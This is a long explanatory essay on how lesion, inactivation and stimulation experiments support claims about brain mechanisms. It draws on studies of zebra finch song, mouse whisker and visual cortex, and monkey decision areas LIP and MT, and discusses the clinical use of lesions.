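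Testing more values in the owl would give much more information. According to Dewey, Moiseff and Konishi found in 1981 that the time difference between the owl's ears, in microseconds, is

$$2.16\,\theta + 1.40$$

where $\theta$ is the sound's angle from straight ahead in degrees. A sound 30 degrees to the right therefore reaches the right ear about 66 microseconds before the left. Nerve fibres carry the signals from the two ears into an area called the nucleus laminaris from opposite sides. The cells there respond when both signals arrive together, so the place where the signals meet depends on the direction of the sound.

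Suppose an experimenter could play a sound from straight ahead and delay the signal from the left ear. A delay of 21.6 microseconds should make the owl turn about 10 degrees to the right, and 43.2 microseconds about 20 degrees. Results like these would support a specific claim about what operation the nucleus laminaris performs, because few other accounts would predict the same angles. If the experimenter removed the nucleus instead, almost any account in which the owl needs it would predict that the owl fails to find the sound.

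This advantage comes from testing many values, so a single change within the normal range doesn't have it. Lesions of different sizes could also provide several values, although killing half the cells is different from halving each cell's firing rate. A series of changes within the normal range can't show what happens when the activity stops altogether, which a doctor treating brain damage often wants to know.

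### Direction selectivity without inhibition

Several of these problems come up in research on starburst amacrine cells, a type of neuron in the retina. Each branch of a starburst cell releases its chemical signal when something in view moves outward along it, from the cell body towards the tip, but not when it moves inward. Bipolar cells excite the branches, and neighbouring starburst cells inhibit one another. Lee and Zhou reported in 2006 that this inhibition contributes to the preference for outward motion. In 2007, Hausselt and colleagues reported that the preference persisted when they blocked the receptors for GABA and glycine, which carry inhibitory signals.

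The second result refutes a presence claim, since a branch can distinguish the two directions without inhibition from its neighbours. It doesn't refute the path claim, because in an intact retina the inhibition might strengthen a preference the branch already has, or the branch and the inhibition might each be able to produce the preference alone.

The interpretation also depends on how researchers define the phenomenon. If they count any preference for outward motion, the block shows that inhibition is unnecessary. If they require a preference as strong as an intact retina's, they need to know how much the preference weakened during the block. A within-range test could lower the inhibition to the level that a fainter stimulus evokes and measure how the preference changes.

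Some ganglion cells, which send signals from the retina to the brain, respond only to motion in one direction. When Yoshida and colleagues eliminated the starburst cells in 2001, the ganglion cells lost this selectivity. That result alone might mean that starburst cells are only a background condition for the selectivity. But later work on the wiring found that each starburst branch connects selectively to ganglion cells that prefer motion opposite to the direction the branch points, which allows it to suppress their responses to motion in the wrong direction. This anatomy makes the lesion result more convincing because it suggests what the missing cells were doing.

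### How much weaker?

A likelihood ratio gives "weaker" a precise meaning. For the path claim, it compares how probable an effect is if the component is on the path with how probable the same effect is if it isn't:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{P(\text{effect} \mid \text{on the path})}{P(\text{effect} \mid \text{not on the path})}$$

Multiplying the prior odds that the component is on the path by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the effect. A ratio of 1 means the effect is no evidence either way. The probabilities in this table are invented. The last column gives the same ratio for an experiment that finds no effect.

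| Test | Chance of an effect if on the path | Chance of an effect if not | Ratio for an effect | Ratio for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.43 |
| Within-range, effects easy to detect | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 | 0.33 |
| Within-range, effects mostly too small to detect | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.89 |

Someone who starts with even odds that the component is on the path should be 70% confident that it is after a lesion causes a deficit. After a within-range intervention has an effect, they should be about 88% confident if such effects are easy to detect, but only 67% confident if most are too small to detect. With these numbers, the within-range test gives stronger positive evidence than the lesion only if it detects more than about 23% of real contributions.

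The difference between the two methods is larger when the experiment finds no effect. A lesion that causes no deficit lowers confidence that the component has a role in the mechanism from 50% to 30%, while a within-range test that misses most real effects lowers it only to 47%.

Four of the five reasons affect these probabilities. Standing conditions and damage beyond the target raise the 0.3, because they make a deficit more likely when the component isn't on the path. Compensation and redundancy make an effect less likely when the component is on the path. They can lower the 0.7 for both types of test, so they don't automatically favour the within-range test. The fifth reason, that one deletion gives one point, mostly concerns the operation claim.

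### What lesions can still establish

Lesions are better evidence about whether a component must be present. Changing a component within its normal range leaves it in place, so this can't directly show what happens without it. If an animal performs normally after a component is completely removed, the animal can do without it in those conditions, even if something else compensated.

This makes removal useful for checking the results of recordings, which often detect activity that a system doesn't need. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that researchers can read the category of a seen object from activity across much of the human visual system, although only some of this activity predicts how people categorise the object. They also report that neural networks can encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require. Researchers can test whether a system uses such information by removing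 it and seeing whether the behaviour changes. If the behaviour stays the same, the system doesn't need the information for that task, although it may still use it when it is available.

Craver similarly argues that people could do a cognitive task without the usual increase in brain blood flow. Preventing the increase counts as a lesion if the component is the increase itself, because that silences it completely. If the component is blood flow, preventing the increase is a within-range intervention, because it only keeps the flow at its resting level. Cutting off the blood supply would stop the task, but this wouldn't show that the task needs the increase.

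Counting a standing condition as a component may not be an error. Craver and colleagues count the bicycle's bracket as a component because it is part of an event between the pedalling and the movement. If they are right, a removal test that picks out the bracket has correctly identified a component, which changes how the two tests compare.

Suppose the first two rows of the table come from testing 100 parts that are on the path and 100 that aren't, and that 20 of the parts off the path are standing conditions too stable to vary. Removing any of these 20 causes a deficit, but none shows an effect in a within-range test. If they count as components, there are 120 components and 80 other parts. Removal then causes a deficit for 90 of the 120 components and 10 of the 80 other parts, so the ratio of the two rates is 6. Within-range tests show effects for 70 of the 120 and 10 of the 80, a ratio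 of about 4.7. A deficit after a lesion becomes stronger evidence that a part is a component than an effect in a within-range test, even though no experimental result has changed.

Baumgartner and Casini object, though, that if standing conditions counted as components, so would things like gravity. A lesion would then be better evidence that something is a component, but learning that it is one would be less informative.

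## What have lesions and inactivations shown about the brain?

Neuroscientists can disable a brain region permanently by destroying it, or temporarily by silencing its neurons with a drug or light, which is called inactivation. Both are lesion-style interventions, but in several experiments silencing a region ruined a behaviour that animals could still perform after the region was destroyed. If the animals needed the region for that behaviour, one might expect them to fail in both cases.

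### Birdsong without Nif

An adult male zebra finch has a learned courtship song that hardly varies from one performance to the next. The song's timing probably comes from a brain region called HVC, which receives excitatory signals from another region, Nif. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds (*Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, 2015). The birds resumed singing two days after the surgery, and their songs were much the same as before.

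The researchers also silenced Nif in five birds with muscimol, a drug that activates receptors for the inhibitory transmitter GABA. These birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs had become variable and unstructured, like those of a young bird just starting to learn. Their syllables varied in length much as they do in birds that have lost HVC, which suggested that silencing Nif had stopped HVC from working properly. Muscimol had no effect on song when the researchers injected it slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, which is evidence against the drug having disrupted song by leaking into HVC.

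Because the lesioned birds had not sung for two days, nobody knew what their songs would have been like in the first few hours. The researchers therefore implanted electrodes that could destroy Nif on one side with an electric current while they recorded from HVC on the same side. The current destroyed more than 80% of Nif in four of 11 birds. In those four, HVC's resting activity fell immediately, then recovered over several hours. The birds sang again after a little over an hour on average, and some of these early songs were badly degraded. Even when a song resembled the old one, HVC's activity followed a very different pattern. The song was reliably back to normal by the second day. By the third day, HVC's activity differed from its old pattern no more than such recordings normally drift. The birds that lost more of Nif showed larger changes in HVC, so the current itself probably didn't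 cause them.

Otchy and colleagues modelled HVC as a chain in which each group of neurons triggers the next, with some additional input from Nif. When they removed that input, many of the model's neurons no longer reached the threshold for firing, so activity moved along the chain more slowly and often stopped early. They then let each neuron adjust its threshold to restore its usual level of firing, a process called homeostasis, and activity reached the end of the chain again. Real birds likewise sang more slowly and broke off more often after losing Nif, and both problems faded over the following days. The researchers note that other mechanisms could also explain the recovery.

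They conclude that Nif has a permissive role in adult song, not an instructive one. An instructive region supplies information or computation that the rest of the system lacks, while a permissive region only keeps other regions in a state where they can work, so it resembles a standing condition.

The recovery alone doesn't establish this, because homeostasis in HVC is a form of compensation, and Nif might contribute more to the song of an intact bird. The better evidence is that each bird regained its own song without practice. If Nif had stored part of the song, HVC could hardly have recovered that part by becoming more excitable. *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* reports a result that fits this view. Shining light on the endings of Nif's fibres in HVC altered HVC's firing in anaesthetised birds, but 200-millisecond flashes during singing made no measurable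 difference to the song, although this test included only four birds.

### The same conflict in rats

Otchy and colleagues found a similar disagreement in the motor cortex of rats. They rewarded rats for pressing a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, and each rat developed its own precise sequence of paw movements. Earlier lesion experiments had shown that rats keep this skill after losing the motor cortex. But when the researchers injected muscimol into the area that controls the forelimb, all five rats performed much worse. Two of them later received larger volumes and then made only a few single presses, earning no rewards.

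One rat went through both procedures. The lowest concentration of muscimol disrupted its movements, but ten days after the researchers destroyed its motor cortex, it performed as well as before. The drug had directly affected far less tissue than the lesion removed.

Stimulating the motor cortex with light too weak to move a resting rat also interfered with the lever presses. With only the silencing and stimulation results, the experimenters might well have concluded that the motor cortex directs the learned movements.

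The explanation is less certain for the rats than for the finches. Researchers haven't yet worked out which circuits produce the rats' skill, so Otchy and colleagues couldn't record from the equivalent of HVC. Rats also need the motor cortex to learn the skill, which is a different phenomenon from performing it.

### Damage at a distance

Neurologists use the term diaschisis for the temporary effects of a local brain injury on distant regions. The loss of activity in HVC after damage to Nif is an example. Giulio Tononi, a neuroscientist who did not take part in the finch study, told The Scientist in *Complications of Brain Manipulations* that one could have suspected such effects, but nobody had shown them so explicitly.

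A lesion can also cause permanent damage in distant parts of the brain. In *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2023) removed the primary visual cortex (V1) from one side of the brain in seven mice. They later found far fewer neurons on that side than on the other in the visual part of the thalamus, a relay station deeper in the brain. The mice were worse at detecting faint patterns than before the surgery, and either the loss of V1 or the loss of thalamic neurons might have been responsible.

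The timing of a test therefore affects which errors of interpretation are likely. Soon after a lesion, an animal may fail the test because distant regions have stopped working normally. Once those regions recover, the animal may succeed because of compensation, or still fail because connected cells have died.

Compensation in HVC can also take much longer. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* describes adult songbirds in which researchers permanently muted many of HVC's inhibitory neurons. The birds' songs were severely disrupted for 30 to 90 days, then became nearly the same as before. Some HVC activity was still abnormal at that point, so a normal song doesn't show that the circuit works as it used to.

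Geneticists face the same problem when they compare knockouts with knockdowns. A knockout permanently disables a gene, often from the start of development, while a knockdown reduces the amount of the gene's product, usually for a limited time. An animal with a knockout may seem healthy because other genes compensated for the loss as it grew, and a sudden knockdown leaves less time for this. But a knockdown can also affect genes other than its target, so a more severe defect doesn't always reveal the target's role. And because some of the product usually remains, a knockdown that has no effect may only mean that the remainder was enough. Otchy and colleagues point out that researchers who study genetic networks already distinguish permissive from instructive functions.

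### Recovery that depends on experience

Mice feel objects with their whiskers, and signals from the whiskers reach a part of the touch cortex called the barrel cortex. *Sensation, movement and learning in the absence of barrel cortex* (Hong, Lacefield and colleagues, 2018) reported experiments on mice trained to release a lever when they felt a pole with one whisker. The researchers silenced excitatory neurons with light, blocking about 95% of their spikes. The ten mice made more mistakes but still did better than chance.

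The mice also moved their whiskers less vigorously, so they touched the pole with less force and missed it more often. This change in movement therefore caused part of the deficit. The rest was sensory, because the mice needed stronger or more frequent contact before they responded.

In 11 mice, researchers removed the barrel cortex on the side of the brain that serves the whisker. The mice performed worse the next day but returned to their earlier level by the following session. They improved between the two sessions rather than gradually within either, so they probably hadn't relearned the task from scratch. They also hadn't switched to another sense, because they performed at chance after the whisker was trimmed.

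In the finches, the passage of time seemed to be enough for recovery. To see if this was true of the mice, Hong and colleagues let another eight rest for three days after the lesion. These mice were still impaired in their first session and recovered only after they returned to the task. The mice therefore seem to need some experience without the barrel cortex to recover.

The researchers also removed the barrel cortex from mice that had never done the task. Of 14 such mice, nine learned it, compared with 11 of 17 unlesioned mice, and the two groups learned at similar rates. The barrel cortex is therefore not essential for learning or performing this task. However, eight trained mice that also had damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a deeper structure, did not recover. Hong and colleagues suggest that the barrel cortex and deeper structures may be redundant, or that the deeper structures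 may normally do the task and are disrupted only when they suddenly lose input from the cortex.

Other tasks give different results. *Columnar Lesions in Barrel Cortex Persistently Degrade Object Location Discrimination Performance* reports lasting impairment in mice that had to judge where an object was, but none in eight mice that only had to detect it. *A rapid whisker-based decision underlying skilled locomotion in mice* reports that barrel cortex lesions barely affected how well mice used their whiskers to clear obstacles in the dark. In *Deficits in Behavioral Functions of Intact Barrel Cortex Following Lesions*, rats had to reach across a gap with their whiskers before jumping it. A week after a lesion, the widest gap they would cross was 3 to 4 centimetres narrower. These findings are compatible because each concerns a different phenomenon. Testing only detection therefore can't show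 that the barrel cortex has no essential role in touch.

### Silencing that lasts as long as the task

Quintana and colleagues tried to separate instructive from permissive roles with an intervention that can last like a lesion but that the experimenter can switch off. They trained 13 mice to lick when they saw a pattern on a screen and measured the faintest contrast the mice could detect. The experiment had three stages:

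1. For six days, light silenced V1 on about a third of the trials. The mice did much worse on those trials.
2. For another six days, light silenced V1 throughout each session, which lasted about an hour. The mice recovered much of their ability.
3. The researchers then went back to silencing V1 on a third of the trials, and the deficit returned.

If V1 were only permissive, the recovery in the second stage would mean that another region had adjusted to losing its input. In that case, or if the mice had permanently switched to a different circuit, they should have coped with brief silencing in the third stage. Quintana and colleagues therefore conclude that mice use V1 by default and rely on another source of visual information only when V1 is unavailable for long enough.

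In the second stage, the mice did about as well in the first fifth of a session as at the end of the one before. If any homeostatic adjustment had disappeared overnight because V1 worked normally between sessions, they should have started each session badly and then improved.

In this experiment, the light reduced firing in V1 by about 76% during continuous silencing, so the mice might have learned to use the signals that remained. Mice whose V1 had been removed also recovered, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. It is also unclear how quickly the mice recovered, because the preprint's main text reports a significant improvement on the first full day of continuous silencing, while a figure caption gives a non-significant result for the same comparison.

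Continuous silencing may not have the same effects as a lesion either. Quintana and colleagues cite a study in which mice could distinguish tones again within hours of losing the auditory cortex, but did not recover when it was silenced for the same length of time. Physical damage may trigger some compensation that silencing does not.

### Silencing two regions at once

In Li and colleagues' 2016 experiment on motor planning, silencing both sides of the brain revealed a redundancy that silencing only one side had not. After one-sided silencing, activity recovered while the mice were still waiting to move, which left little time for slow changes like those seen in HVC.

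Morandell and Huber (2017), in *The role of forelimb motor cortex areas in goal directed action*, found a similar pattern with two motor areas on the same side of the brain. Their mice felt a fast or slow vibration on one paw for a second, waited another second, and then pushed or pulled a joystick depending on the vibration. On an accuracy scale where 0 means guessing, the mice scored 2.1 in normal trials and 0.9 when the researchers silenced both areas during the wait. Silencing either area alone during the wait had no significant effect.

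During the vibration, however, silencing either area was enough to cause errors. The two areas seem to be redundant while a mouse remembers its choice, but not while it is making that choice. An experimenter who silenced one area only during the wait would have missed its role a second earlier. The evidence for redundancy is not conclusive, because silencing one area during the wait produced weaker effects in the same direction. Each area may contribute only part of what the mouse needs.

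Permanent lesions can show redundancy too. *Methods matter* describes research on two regions of the primate brain, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Animals that lose one region have only temporary difficulty, but those that lose both have lasting deficits. Researchers have extended this approach to lesions at many sites.

### Adequate or necessary?

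The biologist Paul Grobstein argued that a lesion can prove a circuit adequate for a behaviour, but can't prove one necessary. If an animal still performs the behaviour, whatever remains of its brain must be enough. If the animal fails, the remaining circuit may be capable of the behaviour but disrupted by the damage, as HVC was soon after the loss of Nif. In *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses*, Seghier and Price (2023) connect Grobstein's argument to earlier work by Karl Lashley, who observed that animals could often overcome the effects of a lesion if an experimenter changed their input or context, or even made another lesion. If a function returns after further damage, it can't have depended on the tissue that the first lesion destroyed.

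Seghier and Price accept Grobstein's argument when the effect of a lesion changes over time, varies between individuals or depends on context. They think researchers can sometimes infer necessity when none of this is true. Even so, they raise several problems with the word "necessary":

- If a patient recovers once other circuits have adapted, it isn't clear that the damaged region was ever necessary.
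- Natural lesions that cause lasting deficits tend to be very large, which makes it hard to tell which part matters.
- A function may need several regions, so damage to any of them can cause the same symptom. The region may be necessary for the function even though a lesion there isn't necessary for the symptom.

They prefer to call a region "critical", meaning that damage to it affects processing and may cause symptoms at some point. They also replace the claim that a lesion always causes a symptom with a claim about probability. If $L$ is the lesion and $S$ the symptom, the claim is

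$$P(S \mid L) > P(S \mid \text{not } L)$$

This inequality can hold for tissue that has nothing to do with the symptom. Strokes follow the brain's blood vessels, so the same stroke often damages a critical region and its neighbours, and the neighbours then become associated with the symptom too. Seghier and Price recommend comparing many patients whose lesions overlap in different ways.

Lesion effects are also hard to interpret because of degeneracy, which means that different sets of brain regions can produce the same behaviour, either in different people or in one person at different times. Genon, Reid and colleagues (2018), in *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, use memory for pairs of items as an example. Someone can remember a pair as a single unit or as two linked items, and the second strategy is more likely to involve the hippocampus. The same hippocampal lesion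 might therefore harm one person's performance more than another's. Averaging their results could make the hippocampus look unimportant, even though one of them relied on it.

Genon and colleagues write that researchers once hoped to use lesions to find the regions necessary for a task and brain imaging to find those sufficient for it. Degeneracy undermined that plan, because if people can produce a behaviour in several ways, there may be no single region that is both necessary and sufficient for it.

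### Why clinicians still use lesions

When brain imaging shows unusual activity in some region in people with a disorder, that activity might cause the symptoms, compensate for them or merely follow from some other cause, as *Using causal methods to map symptoms to brain circuits in neurodevelopment disorders* (Cohen, 2022) points out. A symptom that appears suddenly after an injury gives better evidence about cause, even if the injury acted through distant regions. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* (Joutsa, Lipsman and colleagues, 2023) calls this weakness of imaging the "causality gap". It adds that a lesion can show that damage to a region is sufficient to impair a function, but not that the function fails only when that region is damaged.

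Researchers also use lesion network mapping to study symptoms that arise from damage in many different places. For each patient, they use scans of healthy people to find the regions whose activity normally rises and falls with activity at the site of the patient's lesion. They then look for connections that the lesions causing a symptom have in common. The scans record activity without changing it, so they provide only correlations, and the causal evidence comes from the patients' injuries.

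Cohen describes a study of 713 patients that used this method to identify a network linked to depression. Lesions connected to the network were associated with more depression, and stimulation at sites connected to it was associated with improvement in people without brain injury. The agreement between these results makes the network a more convincing treatment target than either result would alone.

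Lesions have long guided treatment. Joutsa and colleagues describe an accidental surgical lesion in the thalamus that relieved a patient's tremor. Surgeons went on to treat movement disorders with deliberate lesions, and later found that electrically stimulating the same targets gave similar benefits. This led to deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes deliver the current. A randomised trial has since confirmed that lesions made with focused ultrasound, without cutting the skin, can reduce essential tremor. The treatment caused abnormal sensations in about a third of patients and coordination problems in about a third, and these persisted after a year in 9% and 14% of patients respectively.

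For these treatments, a doctor mainly needs to know what happens when a piece of tissue stops working, and a lesion tests that directly. The doctor can choose a useful target without knowing what the tissue did in a healthy brain. But the site where damage causes a symptom may not be the best place to treat it. Joutsa and colleagues suggest that if an injury has permanently destroyed a function, treatment should instead target circuits that could compensate.

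Lesions that happen to relieve a symptom give more direct guidance. Joutsa and colleagues describe 11 lesions in different parts of the brain that each reduced a patient's tremor. All 11 belonged to one circuit, whose hub was the part of the thalamus that surgeons already targeted for tremor. This supports the method, though it didn't give surgeons a new target. A similar study of smokers who lost their addiction after brain damage also identified a circuit, but when Joutsa and colleagues wrote, it was not yet known whether targeting that circuit improves treatment.

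## What happens when recordings and inactivations of the same brain area disagree?

The lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is a region towards the back of a monkey's brain that is active when the monkey plans an eye movement. When a monkey judges which way a pattern is moving and answers with an eye movement, activity in LIP predicts the answer. Yet two monkeys made these judgements about as well as usual after researchers silenced part of LIP. The recordings suggest that LIP is part of the decision mechanism, but the inactivations suggest that it isn't. Neuroscientists still disagree about what LIP contributes.

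### Activity that predicts a choice

Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, used a variant of the moving-dots task from the earlier experiments on area MT. The monkey kept its eyes on a central point while two targets appeared, followed by a display that moved in seven consecutive pulses of 150 milliseconds each. The pulses varied in strength and sometimes in direction. The monkey then looked at one of the targets and earned a reward if its choice matched the net direction of the pulses.

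To do this well, a monkey has to combine evidence over time. A common theory is that some neurons keep a running total, which rises with evidence for one answer and falls with evidence for the other. LIP neurons behave much as this theory predicts. Each responds to targets in one part of the visual field, so researchers place one of the two targets there. The neuron's firing gradually rises before the monkey chooses that target and falls before it chooses the other, more steeply when the motion is stronger. *Thinking in spatial terms* reports that LIP activity still predicted where the monkey would look in a control condition where the dots moved at random, with no overall direction.

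Katz and colleagues recorded from 200 neurons in LIP and 157 in MT, and measured how well each one predicted the monkey's choices. They compared trials that showed exactly the same motion, so that differences in the display couldn't explain differences in firing. Let $r_1$ be a neuron's spike count on a random trial that ended in the choice it prefers, and $r_2$ its count on a random trial that ended in the other choice. The neuron's choice probability is

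$$CP = P(r_1 > r_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(r_1 = r_2)$$

A value of 0.5 means the neuron's firing is unrelated to the choice, and a value of 1 means it predicts the choice perfectly.

### Silencing MT and LIP

Katz and colleagues then injected muscimol, the drug that silenced Nif in the zebra finches, into MT or LIP on one side of the brain. They chose the sites where they had found the most neurons with typical responses, and electrodes nearby confirmed that these neurons had stopped firing. To measure the effect on behaviour, they fitted a curve to the monkeys' choices:

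$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(x-\alpha)}}$$

Here $x$ is the strength of the motion towards one target and $P$ is the probability that the monkey chooses that target. The slope $\beta$ is the monkey's sensitivity and is close to zero if the monkey guesses. The midpoint $\alpha$ is the monkey's bias. A monkey that sees the motion clearly but favours one target has a normal $\beta$ and a shifted $\alpha$.

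| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Mean choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Inactivation sessions | 6 | 21 |
| Change in sensitivity after inactivation | 68.5% lower | 3.7% lower (not statistically significant) |

The monkeys could therefore do without LIP more easily than the other area, even though LIP activity better predicted their choices. Silencing LIP didn't shift their bias either. Nor did it change how much weight they gave to each of the seven pulses, so they hadn't kept up their accuracy by relying more on the beginning or end of the display.

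An inactivation without an effect is only informative if the drug worked. To check this, the researchers flashed two targets and let the monkeys look at whichever they liked. After the injection into LIP, the monkeys chose the target on the side opposite the silenced area about 9% less often, and their eye movements to that side were less accurate. LIP therefore influenced free choices, although the monkeys seemed not to need it when the motion determined the right answer.

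Katz and colleagues suggest that LIP's decision signals might be feedback from other areas, or a result of the monkeys' long training. They also allow that LIP might contribute but be unnecessary in this task because other areas work in parallel with it.

### A bias that fades

In those experiments, the part of the visual field affected by silencing LIP contained one of the targets but not the moving display. Zhou and Freedman (2019), in *Posterior Parietal Cortex Plays a Causal Role in Perceptual and Categorical Decisions*, found that silencing LIP impaired monkeys' decisions more when the display was in the affected part than when a target was. LIP may therefore contribute more to judging what the monkey sees than to choosing where it looks.

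In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated at two time scales* (2022), Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues again placed the targets in the affected field. They suspected that earlier experiments had silenced too little of LIP and had missed a temporary effect. They first mapped the relevant neurons in four monkeys, where they spanned 6 to 10 millimetres of cortex from front to back. Katz and colleagues estimated that they had silenced a sphere about 5 millimetres across, and Jeurissen and colleagues silenced about 1.5 times as much cortex.

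Three of the monkeys received muscimol. In the fourth, the researchers used a virus to add an inhibitory receptor to LIP neurons, then activated the receptor with the drug clozapine. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first.

In the first 100 trials after their first muscimol session, three monkeys chose the target on the side opposite the silenced area less often. The fourth did so in the first 100 trials after a high dose of clozapine. In sessions that began with a clear bias, the monkeys were right about 60% of the time when the correct target was on that side, and 80 to 100% of the time when it was on the other. The bias had nearly disappeared after about 500 trials, even though the neurons were still silent. It also weakened from session to session in the three monkeys given muscimol. The fourth showed no such trend,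 but the researchers varied its dose between sessions, which could have hidden one.

The analysis of how the bias faded within a session included only sessions that began with a statistically significant bias. Some of those sessions may have qualified partly by chance, which would make the fading look somewhat larger than it was. Chance is unlikely to explain all of the fading, because it was gradual and statistically strong in three of the four monkeys.

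At the end of some sessions, the researchers offered two of the monkeys a piece of fruit on each side of the mouth. Both monkeys still strongly preferred the piece on the same side as the silenced area. Their compensation in the trained task had not extended to their behaviour generally.

The effects of inactivation can fade in MT too. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT* (2018), researchers used light to silence small groups of MT neurons that preferred similar directions. This biased the monkeys' choices and confidence, but the effects weakened over tens of minutes. Katz and colleagues inactivated much more of MT and caused a severe deficit, so whether the rest of the brain can compensate may depend on how much tissue is silenced.

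### What might LIP contribute?

LIP might play no part in weighing the evidence. Jeurissen and colleagues mainly found a bias, which they compare to the effect of making one answer more likely or more valuable. The effect on sensitivity was inconsistent across the monkeys. A monkey that neglects one side of space, as in the fruit test, could show the same bias even if other areas evaluated the motion. The result is good evidence that LIP can influence the choice, but weaker evidence that LIP accumulates evidence for it.

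The rising activity might instead reflect the monkey's attention moving from the display to a target it has already chosen. When time pressure makes monkeys prepare an eye movement before they see the dots, LIP activity distinguishes the two choices less strongly on informed decisions than on guesses. If LIP accumulated evidence, its activity should distinguish them more strongly on informed decisions.

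Alternatively, LIP might have a role that other areas can take over. Neurons in the frontal eye field, the superior colliculus and several other areas also track the developing choice. Katz and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none. The monkeys' accuracy was steady within and across sessions, and in 13 sessions the researchers had also tested the monkeys during the drug infusion. Jeurissen and colleagues reply that if only part of LIP was silent, the surrounding neurons might have compensated faster.

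One of their sessions offers some support for this. They normally injected 20 microlitres of muscimol, but one injection of 8 microlitres had no effect on behaviour. Katz and colleagues used 7.4 microlitres on average, at a similar concentration. The comparison is imperfect because the small injection came in that monkey's fourth session, when its bias might have been weak anyway.

LIP in one hemisphere may also be enough for the task. In six sessions, Katz and colleagues put both targets on the side that the silenced LIP serves, to limit any help from the other hemisphere, and still saw no clear change in performance. But Jeurissen and colleagues point out that LIP in the intact hemisphere represents the evidence for and against both targets. Neither team silenced LIP on both sides at once, which is how Li and colleagues found the redundancy in their mice. These possibilities can overlap,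 since the intact hemisphere might be what takes over. Jeurissen and colleagues say they can't tell which neurons compensated.

The display may also matter. Jeurissen and colleagues see little reason to expect LIP to be involved unless the monkey is integrating evidence over time, relying on memory or judging an interval. They suggest that the conspicuous moving elements in Katz and colleagues' display may have discouraged integration. Katz and colleagues also ran two sessions with the traditional moving dots and again found no disruption, but two sessions could easily miss a small or brief effect.

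Inactivation can give more direct evidence about accumulation if the theory predicts a particular pattern of errors. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* reports such a test on the superior colliculus, a midbrain area involved in triggering eye movements. If the colliculus detects when the accumulated evidence is high enough to end the decision, silencing one side should make the monkey need more evidence to choose the target on the opposite side, but no more to choose the other target. The researchers fitted an accumulation model to the monkeys' choices and response times, and estimated that the threshold for the affected target rose by 31.9%. The estimate assumes the accumulation model is correct, but a prediction about both choices and response times is less likely to come true by chance than a prediction that performance will get worse.

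### Driving neurons instead of silencing them

Salzman, Britten and Newsome tested a similarly specific prediction in their 1990 experiment. MT neurons that prefer the same direction of motion lie close together, so current from an electrode can drive a group of them at once. Stimulating these neurons biased monkeys towards the direction the neurons prefer.

If the current had only disrupted MT, the monkeys should have made more mistakes in both directions. A consistent shift in their choices towards the neurons' preferred direction suggests that the neurons' firing counted as evidence for that direction. The experiment therefore provides evidence about what the neurons do, which silencing MT alone does not.

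Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen (2006), in *Microstimulation of macaque area LIP affects decision-making in a motion discrimination task*, did a similar experiment on LIP. They stimulated a cluster of neurons that respond to targets in the same place, and the monkeys chose the target there more often. Jeurissen and colleagues describe this bias as small, and add that response times changed by about as much as expected if the current had altered the running total.

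Katz and colleagues are not convinced. Electrical stimulation can activate areas connected to LIP by sending signals along nerve fibres in both directions, so the shift in choices might come from activity elsewhere. Muscimol is more selective at the injection site because it silences cell bodies without blocking fibres that pass through, but it can still disturb distant areas, as silencing Nif disturbed HVC. In Otchy and colleagues' rats, weak stimulation of the motor cortex disrupted a skill that the rats could perform without that cortex, so an effect of stimulation doesn't show that an animal normally relies on the stimulated area.

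Artificial stimulation also tends to produce activity that the brain doesn't produce by itself. Each pulse of current makes many neighbouring neurons fire almost simultaneously, whereas moving dots make them fire at more varied times. In MT, the current excites neurons that real movement in their preferred direction would excite, but real motion also changes the activity of neurons that prefer other directions and of neurons in other areas. Stimulating the right neurons is therefore not enough to meet Craver and colleagues' matching condition.

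Stimulation can therefore show that firing in an area is able to change a decision, but not whether it normally does. The other experiments help to answer that question for MT, because its neurons respond to motion and silencing them severely impairs the monkeys' judgements. The inactivation results for LIP are much less clear.

### Instructive and permissive roles

Even a clear deficit after inactivation would not show that an area supplies information for the decision, because its role might be permissive, like Nif's in adult birdsong. Quintana and colleagues concluded that the primary visual cortex (V1) is instructive for mice detecting faint patterns. They based this on a three-stage experiment in which mice that had recovered under continuous silencing failed again when brief silencing returned.

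Halfway through one session, the researchers switched from brief to continuous silencing of V1. The mice didn't recover significantly in the rest of that session, but had largely recovered by the next day. Halfway through a later session, the researchers switched back to brief silencing, and the mice soon did worse on trials with V1 silenced than on trials without. If a downstream area had adjusted to the loss of V1, it would have had to undo most of that adjustment in less than a session. This part of the evidence is not decisive, because performance on the silenced trials was not yet significantly worse than it had been under continuous silencing earlier that day.

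The researchers might also have missed a fast adjustment that started over each day, because they checked for one by averaging over the first fifth of each session, or about 11 minutes. But the first time, the mice hadn't recovered after half a session, so the adjustment would have had to become much faster with repetition.

The researchers also checked for simpler explanations. Removing part of the touch cortex affected the task much less than removing V1, so the surgery itself probably didn't cause the deficit. Shining the light made no difference in four mice without a light-sensitive protein.

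The distinction between instructive and permissive areas only partly overlaps with the one between links in a path and standing conditions. An instructive area can't be a standing condition, because to supply information about a pattern its activity has to vary with whether the pattern is present, and a standing condition doesn't change as the mechanism works. A permissive area often is a standing condition, such as a source of steady background excitation. But it could also respond to the pattern without passing on any information that the task requires. Recording would then detect the response, and silencing the area would cause a deficit, so these two results together don't establish an instructive role.

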